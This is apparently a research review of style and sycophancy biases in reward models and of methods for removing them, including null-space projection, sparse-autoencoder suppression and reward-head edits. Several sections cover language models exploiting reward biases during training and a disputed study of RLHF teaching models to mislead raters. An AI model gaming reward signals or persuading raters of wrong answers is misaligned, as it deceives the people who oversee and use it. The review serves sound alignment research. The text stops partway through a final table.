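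## Can style be removed from the score without losing the judgement of correctness?

Simple features such as length, hedging and Markdown can largely be removed from the score without losing the judgement of correctness. When researchers removed them from good reward models, accuracy in picking the correct answer from equally well-presented ones usually fell by a point or two at most, so the models' judgement of correctness doesn't depend much on these features. The preference for agreement with the user has been much harder to remove. A language model trained on the corrected reward may also exploit a different bias.

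Removing style from the score tests whether the model represents style and correctness separately, because removing a direction used for both would damage both. The correct answer has the richer style in RM-Bench's Easy setting and the plainer style in Hard. Perfect removal would bring accuracy on both to the level of the Normal setting without lowering accuracy on Normal. If accuracy ends up higher on Hard than on Easy, the intervention has reversed the model's preference for rich style instead of removing it.

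### What a projection removes

As in the probe tests, null-space projection removes a unit direction p, here for style:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

Each response loses exactly as much of p as it contained. The reward becomes

r′ = w·h′ + b = (w − (w·p)p)·h + b

At the last layer, removing the direction p from the hidden states has the same effect on the score as removing p from the weights w of a linear reward head. If w·p is zero, no score changes, however well a probe predicts style from the component along p.

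Suppose correct and incorrect answers differ along a direction c, also of length 1, whose cosine with p is 0.6. The projection turns c into c − 0.6p, which has length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so a probe could probably still detect correctness. If the cosine were 0.9, the remaining length would be only 0.44.

The effect on the score also depends on the reward head's weights. Suppose the style direction is p = (1, 0) and the correctness direction is c = (0.6, 0.8). With weights w = (1, 1), being correct adds 1.4 points before the projection removes style and 0.8 after. With w = (3, −0.5), being correct also adds 1.4 points before the projection but subtracts 0.4 after, because this head rewarded correctness only through the part that overlaps with style. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply after style is removed, even though most of the correctness vector remains.

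Accuracy can also fall because the researcher estimated p from data in which style and correctness go together. Content-matched pairs reduce this risk.

### Removing length

For such pairs, Fein and colleagues used verbose and concise versions of the same correct GSM8K solutions. They computed p as the difference in mean hidden state between the two versions and projected it out at the last layer, which they call nulling. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one before and after nulling.

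| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-0.6B) | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI (Llama-3.1-8B) | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The four newer models had penalised verbose solutions. Nulling reduced this penalty and left accuracy on concise solutions almost unchanged, so the penalty in these models is largely separate from whatever detects errors. In DeBERTa, nulling eliminated the high accuracy on verbose solutions, because that accuracy had come from length rather than from a judgement of correctness.

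Nulling the direction also has an effect outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the rank correlation between DeBERTa's reward and response length from 0.611 to 0.067. Mean accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa had little accuracy to lose, since it scored only 26.4% before nulling and random choice among four responses gives about 25%. The two strongest models are better evidence that nulling preserves accuracy, since their scores changed by no more than 0.1 points. The AllenAI model, however, lost 1.9 points.

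In the four newer models, nulling length slightly raised the correlation between reward and length, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model. This makes sense if p carried a penalty for verbosity, as it did on GSM8K. So these models' overall tendency to score longer responses higher comes from something else, perhaps other directions or longer responses being better.

Fein and colleagues then used new probes to test how nulling affects selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 held-out GSM8K problems, and each reward model picked one. Nulling raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Their rewards had hardly varied with length among solutions to the same problem, so nulling had almost nothing to remove. The experiment shows that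 nulling does little harm to good reward models, but it doesn't show that nulling helps them.

### Removing hedging and stated confidence

Nulling a hedging direction worked better. Before nulling, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in every model, and mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

Nulling also revealed a dependence on correctness that the hedging penalty had hidden. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one in 99.7% of cases where it could identify the correct answer among unhedged answers, and in 98.6% where it could not. After nulling, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. The model now scored the direct version higher mainly where it could identify the correct answer, which is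 close to what one would want.

Stated confidence is harder to handle because it can carry real information. The test with answers labelled as low, medium or high confidence measured the correlation between the confidence level a model favored and its ability to identify the correct answer. Nulling the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-V2, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in the Llama version. Removing only half of the component in the Llama version left the correlation at 0.353. The Llama model's response to stated confidence was already partly justified, and full removal discarded the useful part along with the bias.

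### Why agreement with the user resists removal

Fein and colleagues also added a suggestion to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. On questions a model answered correctly without the suggestion, it favored a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers built a direction from answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not, and projected it out. In the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-V2, on the reasoning benchmark BigBench, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its agreement with helpful ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

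The direction represents agreement whether or not the user is right, so it is not very surprising that removing it also causes a loss of agreement with users who are right. To keep only that agreement, researchers would need a direction that separates it from agreement with users who are wrong.

Fein and colleagues used iterative null-space projection to look for a linear direction that separates agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. The first classifier had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.61 in four models and 0.77 in the fifth. For length and hedging, the first classifier reached 0.81 to 1.00. The final hidden states therefore contain little linear information about whether the user was right, at least when one classifier has to work for every question. This test is demanding because the classifier must recognise correct answers across unrelated questions. Comparing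 two answers to the same question would be easier and closer to how people use a reward model.

Other results in the same appendix support the distinction between simple and complex biases less well. Fein and colleagues classify a preference for the writing style of particular language models as complex, yet one removal lowered the AUROC for that style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. They classify length as simple, but its AUROC was still 0.66 and 0.77 in two of the reward models after the same treatment.

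### Suppressing features in earlier layers

A projection at the last layer acts on what the earlier layers have computed. Sun and colleagues' method, SteerRM, intervenes earlier, in the layers where they had found Markdown features. They pass each token's hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, set the selected features to zero and replace the hidden state with the decoded result. The later layers then use the edited hidden state.

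The researchers suppressed ten features in each of six reward models. On RM-Bench, accuracy on Hard rose by 7.3 points on average, while Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal fell by about 1. The table gives accuracy for three of the models, including a run in which the researchers took the ten features found in Skywork and suppressed them in the other models.

| Reward model | Features suppressed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
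|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Skywork | Its own | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| URM | None | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| URM | Its own | 78.3 | 73.0 | 61.0 |
| URM | Skywork's | 72.7 | 72.6 | 67.9 |
| Tulu | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tulu | Its own | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Tulu | Skywork's | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

Suppressing the ten features reduced the effect of richer style in Skywork by about a third, from 0.74 to 0.48 on the same bell-curve calculation. The effect of correctness barely changed, going from 0.67 to 0.65. The remaining effect of style may not come from Markdown at all, since richer style in RM-Bench also means more detail.

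URM with Skywork's features comes closest to perfect removal. Its three scores are nearly equal, and its Normal score is only about a point lower than before. URM's developers trained it from Skywork, so both models plausibly use these features in the same way.

Removing the same features from Tulu, which has a different training history, lowered its average across the three splits from 66.5% to 60.0%. Its score on Hard rose by 28.4 points, but its score on Normal fell by more than 10. Hard also ended above Easy, so the preference for rich style had reversed. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses these features to assess clarity or structure. Markdown features that can be safely removed from one model may matter to the judgement of another model built on the same base.

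The size of the improvement also depends on which features are chosen. When Sun and colleagues chose Skywork's features from 100 pairs of Markdown and plain responses instead of 500, six of the ten stayed the same, but the gain on Hard shrank from 9.2 points to 1.4. A few features probably account for most of the effect. Sun and colleagues describe performance with 100 pairs as comparable to the default, which is true of the overall average but not of Hard.

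Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead. Their method, CIRM, takes the neurons that correlate most strongly with five measures of style and fixes each at its median over 500 validation examples. These neurons then have the same value for both responses, so they can't pass a difference in style on to the score. CIRM reverses the ranking of the two answers about autumn leaves, giving the plain correct one −3.0625 and the one with the made-up hormone −3.1250.

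That example makes the method look stronger than it is. On RM-Bench, CIRM raised GRM's Hard score from 45.7% to 47.6% but lowered FsfairX's from 49.8% to 49.0%, and the Normal score hardly changed for either model. In FsfairX, the search for good settings selected only about 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons. Many other neurons may carry the same information about length, and if so, fixing the selected ones would leave most of it in place.

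Shinoda and colleagues also tested two corrections that only adjust the final score. One subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the other subtracts a smooth curve fitted to reward against length. The results for FsfairX depend heavily on which test is used.

| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
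| Penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length curve subtracted | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

Subtracting the curve made the model favor the plainer answer, so its Hard score rose by 30 points but its average did not improve. A higher Hard score alone therefore doesn't show better judgement. The simple penalty did better than CIRM on Normal, Hard and the average. Its gain on Normal may be partly because wrong chat answers in RM-Bench tend to be slightly longer than correct ones, even when the styles match.

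### Does removal need a sparse autoencoder?

Sun and colleagues conclude that it does, while Fein and colleagues removed directions without one and lost little accuracy. The two groups performed different operations, so their results may not contradict each other.

As an alternative to SteerRM, Sun and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain responses at each target layer. They then subtracted this average, d, from every hidden state at that layer:

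h′ = h − d

Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% in all six models. The paper attributes this drop to entanglement, meaning that d mixes formatting with signals the model needs to judge content.

Subtracting d is not a projection. It moves a plain response just as far as a Markdown one, even though the plain response has no Markdown to remove. At the last layer it would do nothing to the rankings, because the shift cancels when one compares two responses:

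w·(h_A − d) − w·(h_B − d) = w·(h_A − h_B)

So the damage must come from how later layers process hidden states that the shift has made unlike any that occurred in training.

Repeating the shift at several layers makes it worse, because a difference present at layer 1 usually persists to layer 5. If d stayed the same across ten layers, subtracting it at each one would remove 10d in total. Projecting out the same direction ten times has the same effect as doing it once, unless a layer adds the direction back.

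Skywork's scores fit this account of overcorrection. After the subtraction, it scored 20.8% on Easy, 54.0% on Normal and 81.5% on Hard. It came to favor the plainer answer about as strongly as it had favored the richer one before, and it lost nearly all its ability to judge correctness. A model that had simply lost all useful information would score about 50% on all three. One possible reason for the reversal is that the shift applies to every token, so it may disturb longer responses more. Among the other models, only URM's preference reversed as clearly.

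This experiment shows that subtracting a constant at several layers is a bad way to remove Markdown, but not that removal needs a sparse autoencoder. A fair comparison would project out the same Markdown direction, either in the early layers or at the last one, and report all three RM-Bench splits. Trying a smaller multiple of d would also help distinguish overcorrection from entanglement. If overcorrection were the problem, some smaller shift should bring Easy and Hard together without much loss on Normal.

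### Editing the reward head

Two further methods change only the weights of the reward head, and their results also count against the need for sparse features. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, remove several directions at once. They wrote matched pairs of legal and policy answers in which the wrong answer keeps the length and structure of the correct one but has a single flaw, such as a missing caveat or an invented authority. For each type of flaw, they took the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly and averaged the difference between the two hidden states. The new weights are

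w′ = w − αPw

where P projects onto the space that these directions span. With one direction and α = 1, this is the same operation as nulling.

Across eight reward models, accuracy on held-out pairs rose by an average of 24 points for the targeted types of flaw and by about one point for the other types. The average gain on the Hard split of RM-Bench was 5.3 points, though half of it came from RM-Mistral-7B. The Hard result isn't a fully independent test, because the researchers also looked at RM-Bench when they chose α.

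The chosen values of α are all above 1, so the edit reverses the head's use of these directions instead of just deleting it. RM-Mistral-7B, which improved the most, also has the largest α, at 2.5. Its edited head penalises the directions one and a half times as strongly as the original head rewarded them.

In HARVE, Liu and colleagues also examined how style combines with other causes of error. They estimated a style direction from the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of correct responses to other questions. Its cosine with the error directions averaged 0.40, so removing it would leave about 92% of a typical error direction's length. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of the error directions orthogonal to the style direction raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the complete error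 directions raised it by 16.7.

They conclude that style and the other components interact, but a linear head only adds up contributions, so they can't interact there. The pattern could instead come from counting right and wrong rankings. Suppose style gives a wrong answer a lead of 0.40 points and the rest of the error direction gives it 0.46, while everything else favors the correct answer by 0.30. The wrong answer stays ahead if either part is removed alone, and the correct answer comes first only when both are removed. On this reading, style contributes to the errors but often isn't enough to cause them by itself, which also explains why removing it alone did so little.

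In BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues choose the edit to suit each new data set. They train an encoder in which particular entries stand for length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each attribute a, they compute the covariance between the hidden state and that entry, z_a, and remove this direction from the head:

C_a = Cov(h, z_a)

w′ = w − λ(w·C_a / C_a·C_a)C_a

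With λ = 1, the new weights w′ are orthogonal to C_a, so the covariance between the new reward and the attribute, w′·C_a, is zero on the data used to compute C_a. For a new data set, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't require human preference labels.

Combining several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, 18.0 points on Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with preference, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of judging biases. A single edit raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by 6.2 points. Removing the direction that the autoencoder's decoder assigns to the attribute, which is the direction a sparse autoencoder would normally supply, raised it by only 0.5. The sparse feature was therefore useful here for finding the attribute but not for removing it.

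Removing a covariance direction takes out everything that varies with the attribute, which probably explains its larger effect. It is also riskier, because if longer answers in the source data tend to be more accurate, C_a for length contains some of the signal for accuracy. The researchers guard against this by limiting how far accuracy may fall on ordinary preference pairs. Using a separate strength for each attribute worked better than using one shared strength.

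Neither HARVE nor BiasReducer reports Easy or Normal scores on RM-Bench. Learning to penalise rich style would improve a model's results on Hard, and on votes chosen because style conflicts with preference, just as learning to ignore it would. The length curve that raised FsfairX to 80.1% on Hard is an example. These gains therefore show that the edits weaken or reverse the effect of style. The edited models would have to be run on Easy and Normal to show how much judgement of correctness survives.

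### Does another bias take its place?

All these tests score fixed collections of responses. In training, a language model produces new responses that raise the reward, and blocking one way of raising it may encourage another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with rewards from the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

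The strongest penalty reduced average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The language model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 but predicted less accurately whether the model was right, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused these changes.

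Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. The small rise in confidence fits that interpretation, since hedges take up words and reward models penalise them anyway. It is less clear that confidence explains the 15-point loss in accuracy. A strong penalty on length may also have taught the model to leave out steps or facts it needed, in which case the change in confidence was only part of the problem. Sycophancy did not change significantly, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady.

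They also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or harms quality, even if the true quality of every response is known. Suppose a reward depends on correctness, length and confidence, and a researcher removes the effect of length. A language model that already writes as confidently as it can can't raise its reward with more confidence, so training may improve its answers. A more cautious model can raise its reward just by sounding surer. The corrected reward model and its benchmark scores are the same in both cases.

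Probe nulling passed part of the stricter test. Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the nulling paper, used the nulled reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts. After an adjustment for length, another language model preferred the nulled models' choices to the original models' choices for four of the five reward models. The exception was the AllenAI model, with a win rate of 46.2%. The length-curve correction improved two of the models and harmed two. It had nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length across all prompts together, but selection compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation was slightly stronger than before.

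Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two different language models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting responses. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. The BiasReducer experiments, which are not in the part of the survey they describe, come fairly close to doing so. Liu and colleagues also trained their two language models with the edited version of RM-Mistral-7B. Qwen3-4B's average response length fell from 331 words with the original rewards to 285 with the edited ones, and its quality rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average fell from 318 words to 291, with practically the same quality. Sycophancy fell in both models. The experiment didn't measure stated confidence or correctness against a reference, both of which got worse under the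 length penalty.

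## What do human preference data teach a reward model?

A reward model trained on human preference data learns to favor structured, direct and often longer answers, and to favor correct ones only as far as the raters could recognize them as correct. Most of the features involved seem to exist in the language model before preference training, which mainly changes how much each one adds to the reward.

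A reward model might score bold text higher because raters like it. Or raters might not care about bold text, but the language models that write the best answers also use it most, so it appears more often in preferred responses. A third possibility is that the pretrained model represents bold text in the same direction as other signs of good writing, so rewarding those signs rewards bold text too. The remedy depends on the cause, because using different response pairs would remove an accidental correlation from the data but would not change what raters like.

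The labels alone are often not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions fit the same preference data, however many pairs it contains. If the answer with more bold text were also the more accurate one in every pair, a reward for bold text and a reward for accuracy would rank all the pairs identically.

### Length and formatting in the data

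A 2024 paper by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that the longer response was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference data sets. In reward models trained on such data, reward correlated strongly with length.

Ranking alone can produce this kind of amplification. A reward model that detected only length could match a 60% win rate for longer responses by scoring them slightly higher, but it would then rank the longer response first in every pair.

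How much formatting appears to sway large public votes depends on what researchers hold constant. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's regression on Chatbot Arena votes, length was the strongest style factor. A lead of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by about 28%, while the same lead in lists, headers or bold text raised them by 3% or less. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of formatting on votes from the same website, now called LMArena. With length held constant, Markdown formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points.

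The two results may be compatible. Li and colleagues estimated the strength of each language model along with the effects of style, so they could attribute the wins of a strong model that used a lot of Markdown to its strength. Movva and colleagues controlled only for the difference in word count, so their 19 points could include some of the advantage of better models that happen to format more. They also measured headings, lists and bold text as one feature, while Li and colleagues divided the effect among separate counts.

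Movva and colleagues derived their features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They converted each response into a text embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning and wording, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features, about four of them active per pair, to reconstruct these differences. A language model described each feature from example pairs, and a regression estimated how well the feature predicted the raters' choices, controlling for response length. The table shows some of the results for five data sets.

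| Data set | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
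| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Across data sets, people consistently prefer structured formatting and direct, relevant answers. Most other preferences are specific to one data set, and some conflict. Arena voters dislike refusals, while the annotators of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data, dislike answers that go along with violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix such data sets, which gives the reward model contradictory labels for similar behavior.

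The topic of sustainability probably accompanied the rejected responses without being the reason annotators rejected them. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could easily learn to penalise the topic instead of the irrelevance, and then apply the penalty to questions where sustainability is relevant.

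Preferences for formatting also vary between people. Annotators in Community Alignment disagreed more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives each response a single score has to average over this disagreement, so it learns to score lists higher.

The way developers produce the responses limits what a reward model can learn from the labels. If both responses in every pair had the same tone, for example, the labels could not teach it which tone people prefer. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, so the responses in a pair differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to express different values, so the style is fairly constant and the content varies.

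Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness, so these results do not show that raters value style above correctness. Their 32 features predicted preferences with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, so the reward model also learned something that the features missed.

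### What raters reward when they cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a language model's choice of answer with its argument for that choice. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. To finish the passage in that time, they would have had to read at about five times normal speed, so they had to rely heavily on the argument.

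Wen and colleagues then trained the language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena preferences, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When it was trained on judgements of this specific task, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Accuracy barely changed in either case. They conclude that RLHF made the language model better at persuading people but not more accurate.

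That conclusion is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected and repeated one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the jump from 46.7% to 70.2% is no longer good evidence of the effect's size in ordinary training.

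This criticism applies less to the ratings from before RLHF, which already show how little the raters could check. They misjudged the original model's answers 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Programmers given ten minutes per program were wrong 31.3% of the time, and they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it passed all of them (0.49).

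Noisy labels of this kind weaken the reward for correctness. Suppose raters prefer the correct answer in 58% of pairs and, independently, the longer answer in 60%. Under the standard loss, the best reward adds about 0.32 for being correct and 0.41 for being longer, so a long wrong answer outranks a short correct one. If raters preferred the correct answer 95% of the time, correctness would add 2.94 and length would rarely matter. The example is simplified, since Wen's raters judged single answers rather than pairs, but it shows how a reward model can fit its data perfectly and still reward style more than correctness on questions that raters find hard.

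Confidence is one of the cues raters may use instead. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. People also disliked uncertainty in HH-RLHF and preferred unqualified answers on Reddit. Both preferences match the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in all five of their reward models. In PRISM, however, annotators discussing contested topics such as abortion and religion preferred answers that did not assert a definitive opinion.

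### Sensitivity to one language model's way of writing

Language models write many of the responses in preference data, so a reward model could also learn to recognise a particular model's style. Fein and colleagues measured this with panel-relative cross-entropy. For a prompt x and response y, they computed how predictable the response is to language model m:

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

The value is negative, and closer to zero for more predictable text. Dividing by bytes allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. But a simple, common sentence is predictable to every model, so the researchers subtracted the median value for the other models in a panel:

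Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models

If model m gives a response −0.60 per byte and the median of the other models is −0.70, then Δs_m is +0.10, and the response is unusually typical of m. Fein and colleagues calculated Δs_m for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, and then computed its rank correlation with the reward.

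For each of the five reward models, the correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value. The strongest was 0.37, between the reward from the Qwen3-0.6B version of Skywork-V2 and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. The DeBERTa model's reward had a correlation of −0.23 with text typical of Gemma-2-9B. Squaring a correlation gives a rough measure of how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with a style, which is about 1% on average and 14% for the strongest correlation.

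A reward model can favor text typical of a language model other than the one it was built on. The Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B has a correlation of 0.06 with text typical of Qwen3-8B, but 0.17 with text typical of Llama-3.1-8B. All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, favor text typical of Qwen2.5-7B.

The training data may explain more of the pattern than the base model does. Across the ten language models, the correlations for the Llama and Qwen3-8B versions of Skywork-V2, which share a training pipeline, agree closely (r = 0.92). Those for the Skywork-V2 and AllenAI models built on Llama 3.1 8B agree less well (r = 0.54). But ten language models are too few to be sure, and the AllenAI model's correlations also agree closely (r = 0.87) with those of the smallest Skywork-V2 model, which has a different base model and training pipeline.

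Answer quality is another possible explanation. All three Skywork-V2 models give lower rewards to text typical of the two Llama 2 models, which date from 2023, while the older DeBERTa model gives it higher rewards. The newer reward models may be penalising a recognisable style, or they may be correctly scoring weaker answers lower. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to rewrite the same answer in several models' styles, check that its content had not changed, and compare the rewards.

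### What was there before preference training

Several results suggest that reward models inherit their style features from the pretrained language model. Sun and colleagues used a dictionary trained on the original Llama to find Markdown features in reward models, and they could suppress some of those features across models with the same base. In MRMBench, a probe for verbosity did almost as well on a chat model as on the reward model trained from it, although neither clearly beat its baseline on the easier version of the benchmark. Kulumba and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on authorship represented style almost identically to a network without that training.

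Liu and colleagues, with SparseRM, and Zhang and colleagues, with SARM, also built reward models largely from features that a language model already has. Both projects show that preference training can work by weighting these features, but not that ordinary reward training, which changes the whole network, works this way.

If the features are inherited and training sets their weights, reward models trained on the same data should depend on style to a similar degree even when their base models differ. Wang and colleagues trained four language models on the same Skywork preference data and ran RM-Bench on each, which allows a rough test of this.

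| Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of richer style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 | 67.2 | 41.5 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 71.5 | 46.6 | 0.65 |

The last column gives the effect of richer style, calculated from the Normal and Hard scores with the same bell-curve method as before. It stays between 0.65 and 0.73, although the models come from two companies and the largest is more than ten times the size of the smallest. Among the six reward models in Sun and colleagues' main test, all built on Llama 3.1 8B but trained in different ways, the effect ranges from 0.54 for URM to 1.05 for Tulu. How much style counts therefore seems to depend more on the preference data and training method than on the base model.

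The same is not true of every bias. Fein and colleagues listed several possible answers in the question and measured how a reward model's accuracy changed when the correct one came first instead of last. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy changed by 24.3 points for the Llama version of Skywork-V2 and 7.5 for the Qwen3-8B version. It changed by 18.2 points for the AllenAI model, which is also built on Llama, so the base model may matter here. But on BigBench, accuracy did not change for the Llama version of Skywork-V2 and changed by 9.5 points for the Qwen3-8B version.

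Christian's 2025 comparison of ten open reward models looked for biases by scoring every token in a model's vocabulary as a complete reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One-token replies can't contain lists, headings or padding, so differences in the scores must come from the words themselves. The models overvalued common tokens, and their scores changed with how the question was framed. Raters probably didn't prefer common words for their own sake. The bias may instead come from how often words appeared in pretraining data or in preferred responses.

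Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how these results extend to realistic prompts. This is a reasonable objection because preference data contain few one-word answers, and a reward model's scores for unfamiliar inputs may not be a good guide to how it ranks two full responses. The method is better at finding associations nobody thought to look for than at measuring how much they matter in practice.

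### Rewards without a reward head

How a model computes its reward also affects what it learns from the same preference pairs. A language model can serve as a reward model without a reward head. One compares the probability it gives a response with the probability from a reference model, usually the same model before preference training:

r = β log (P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x))

Here β is a positive constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models on preference pairs, uses this implicit reward. Implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones, which have a reward head, even when both are trained with the same data, loss and starting model. In 2025, Noam Razin and colleagues concluded that this is because implicit reward models rely more on the particular tokens in a response.

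A simplified case with one-token responses and frozen hidden states shows why. An explicit reward model computes w·h from a hidden state that includes the response. Training on one preference pair changes the reward of a new response, with hidden state h′, in proportion to

h′·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

If a reward model's hidden states for "Correct" and "Yes" are similar, and so are those for "Wrong" and "No", then training it to prefer "Yes" over "No" also teaches it to prefer "Correct" over "Wrong".

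An implicit reward model instead uses the hidden state of the prompt, h_x, and a separate output vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The difference in log-probability between two tokens A and B is

(u_A − u_B)·h_x

If the hidden states are held fixed, training an implicit reward model on "Yes" and "No" changes only the output vectors for those two tokens. The difference between "Correct" and "Wrong" stays the same, even though these words are similar in meaning to "Yes" and "No". In practice, training also changes the hidden states, so some of what the model learns carries over to other words. But Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models still often did worse when the test responses were worded differently from the training responses.

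Dependence on particular tokens may make a reward model's scores more sensitive to style. The asterisks around bold text are the same tokens in a recipe and in a proof, so an implicit reward model that learned to favor them in recipes could also favor them in proofs. The tokens that make a proof correct, by contrast, differ from problem to problem. Razin and colleagues also rejected the more intuitive explanation that implicit reward models struggle because they must be able to write a good answer to recognise one.

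### Changing the data and retraining

Researchers can test what preference data teach by changing the data's labels or weights, training again and comparing the two reward models. Movva and colleagues used this method to test the effect of Arena voters' dislike of refusals. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the best response in only 8.9% of safety prompts on RewardBench 2, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. The retrained model scored 46.2%, so the original votes had taught the first model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly.

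The researchers behind *SAFER* used a reward model's own features to choose which pairs to change. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and fitted a sparse autoencoder to the hidden states. For each feature i, they compared its total activation on preferred responses, h⁺, with its total on rejected ones, h⁻:

s_i = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and 32 received the top rating. The researchers then ranked the training pairs by how strongly these features separated the two responses. The table shows RewardBench accuracy after they reversed 5% of the labels and retrained.

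| Pairs reversed | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
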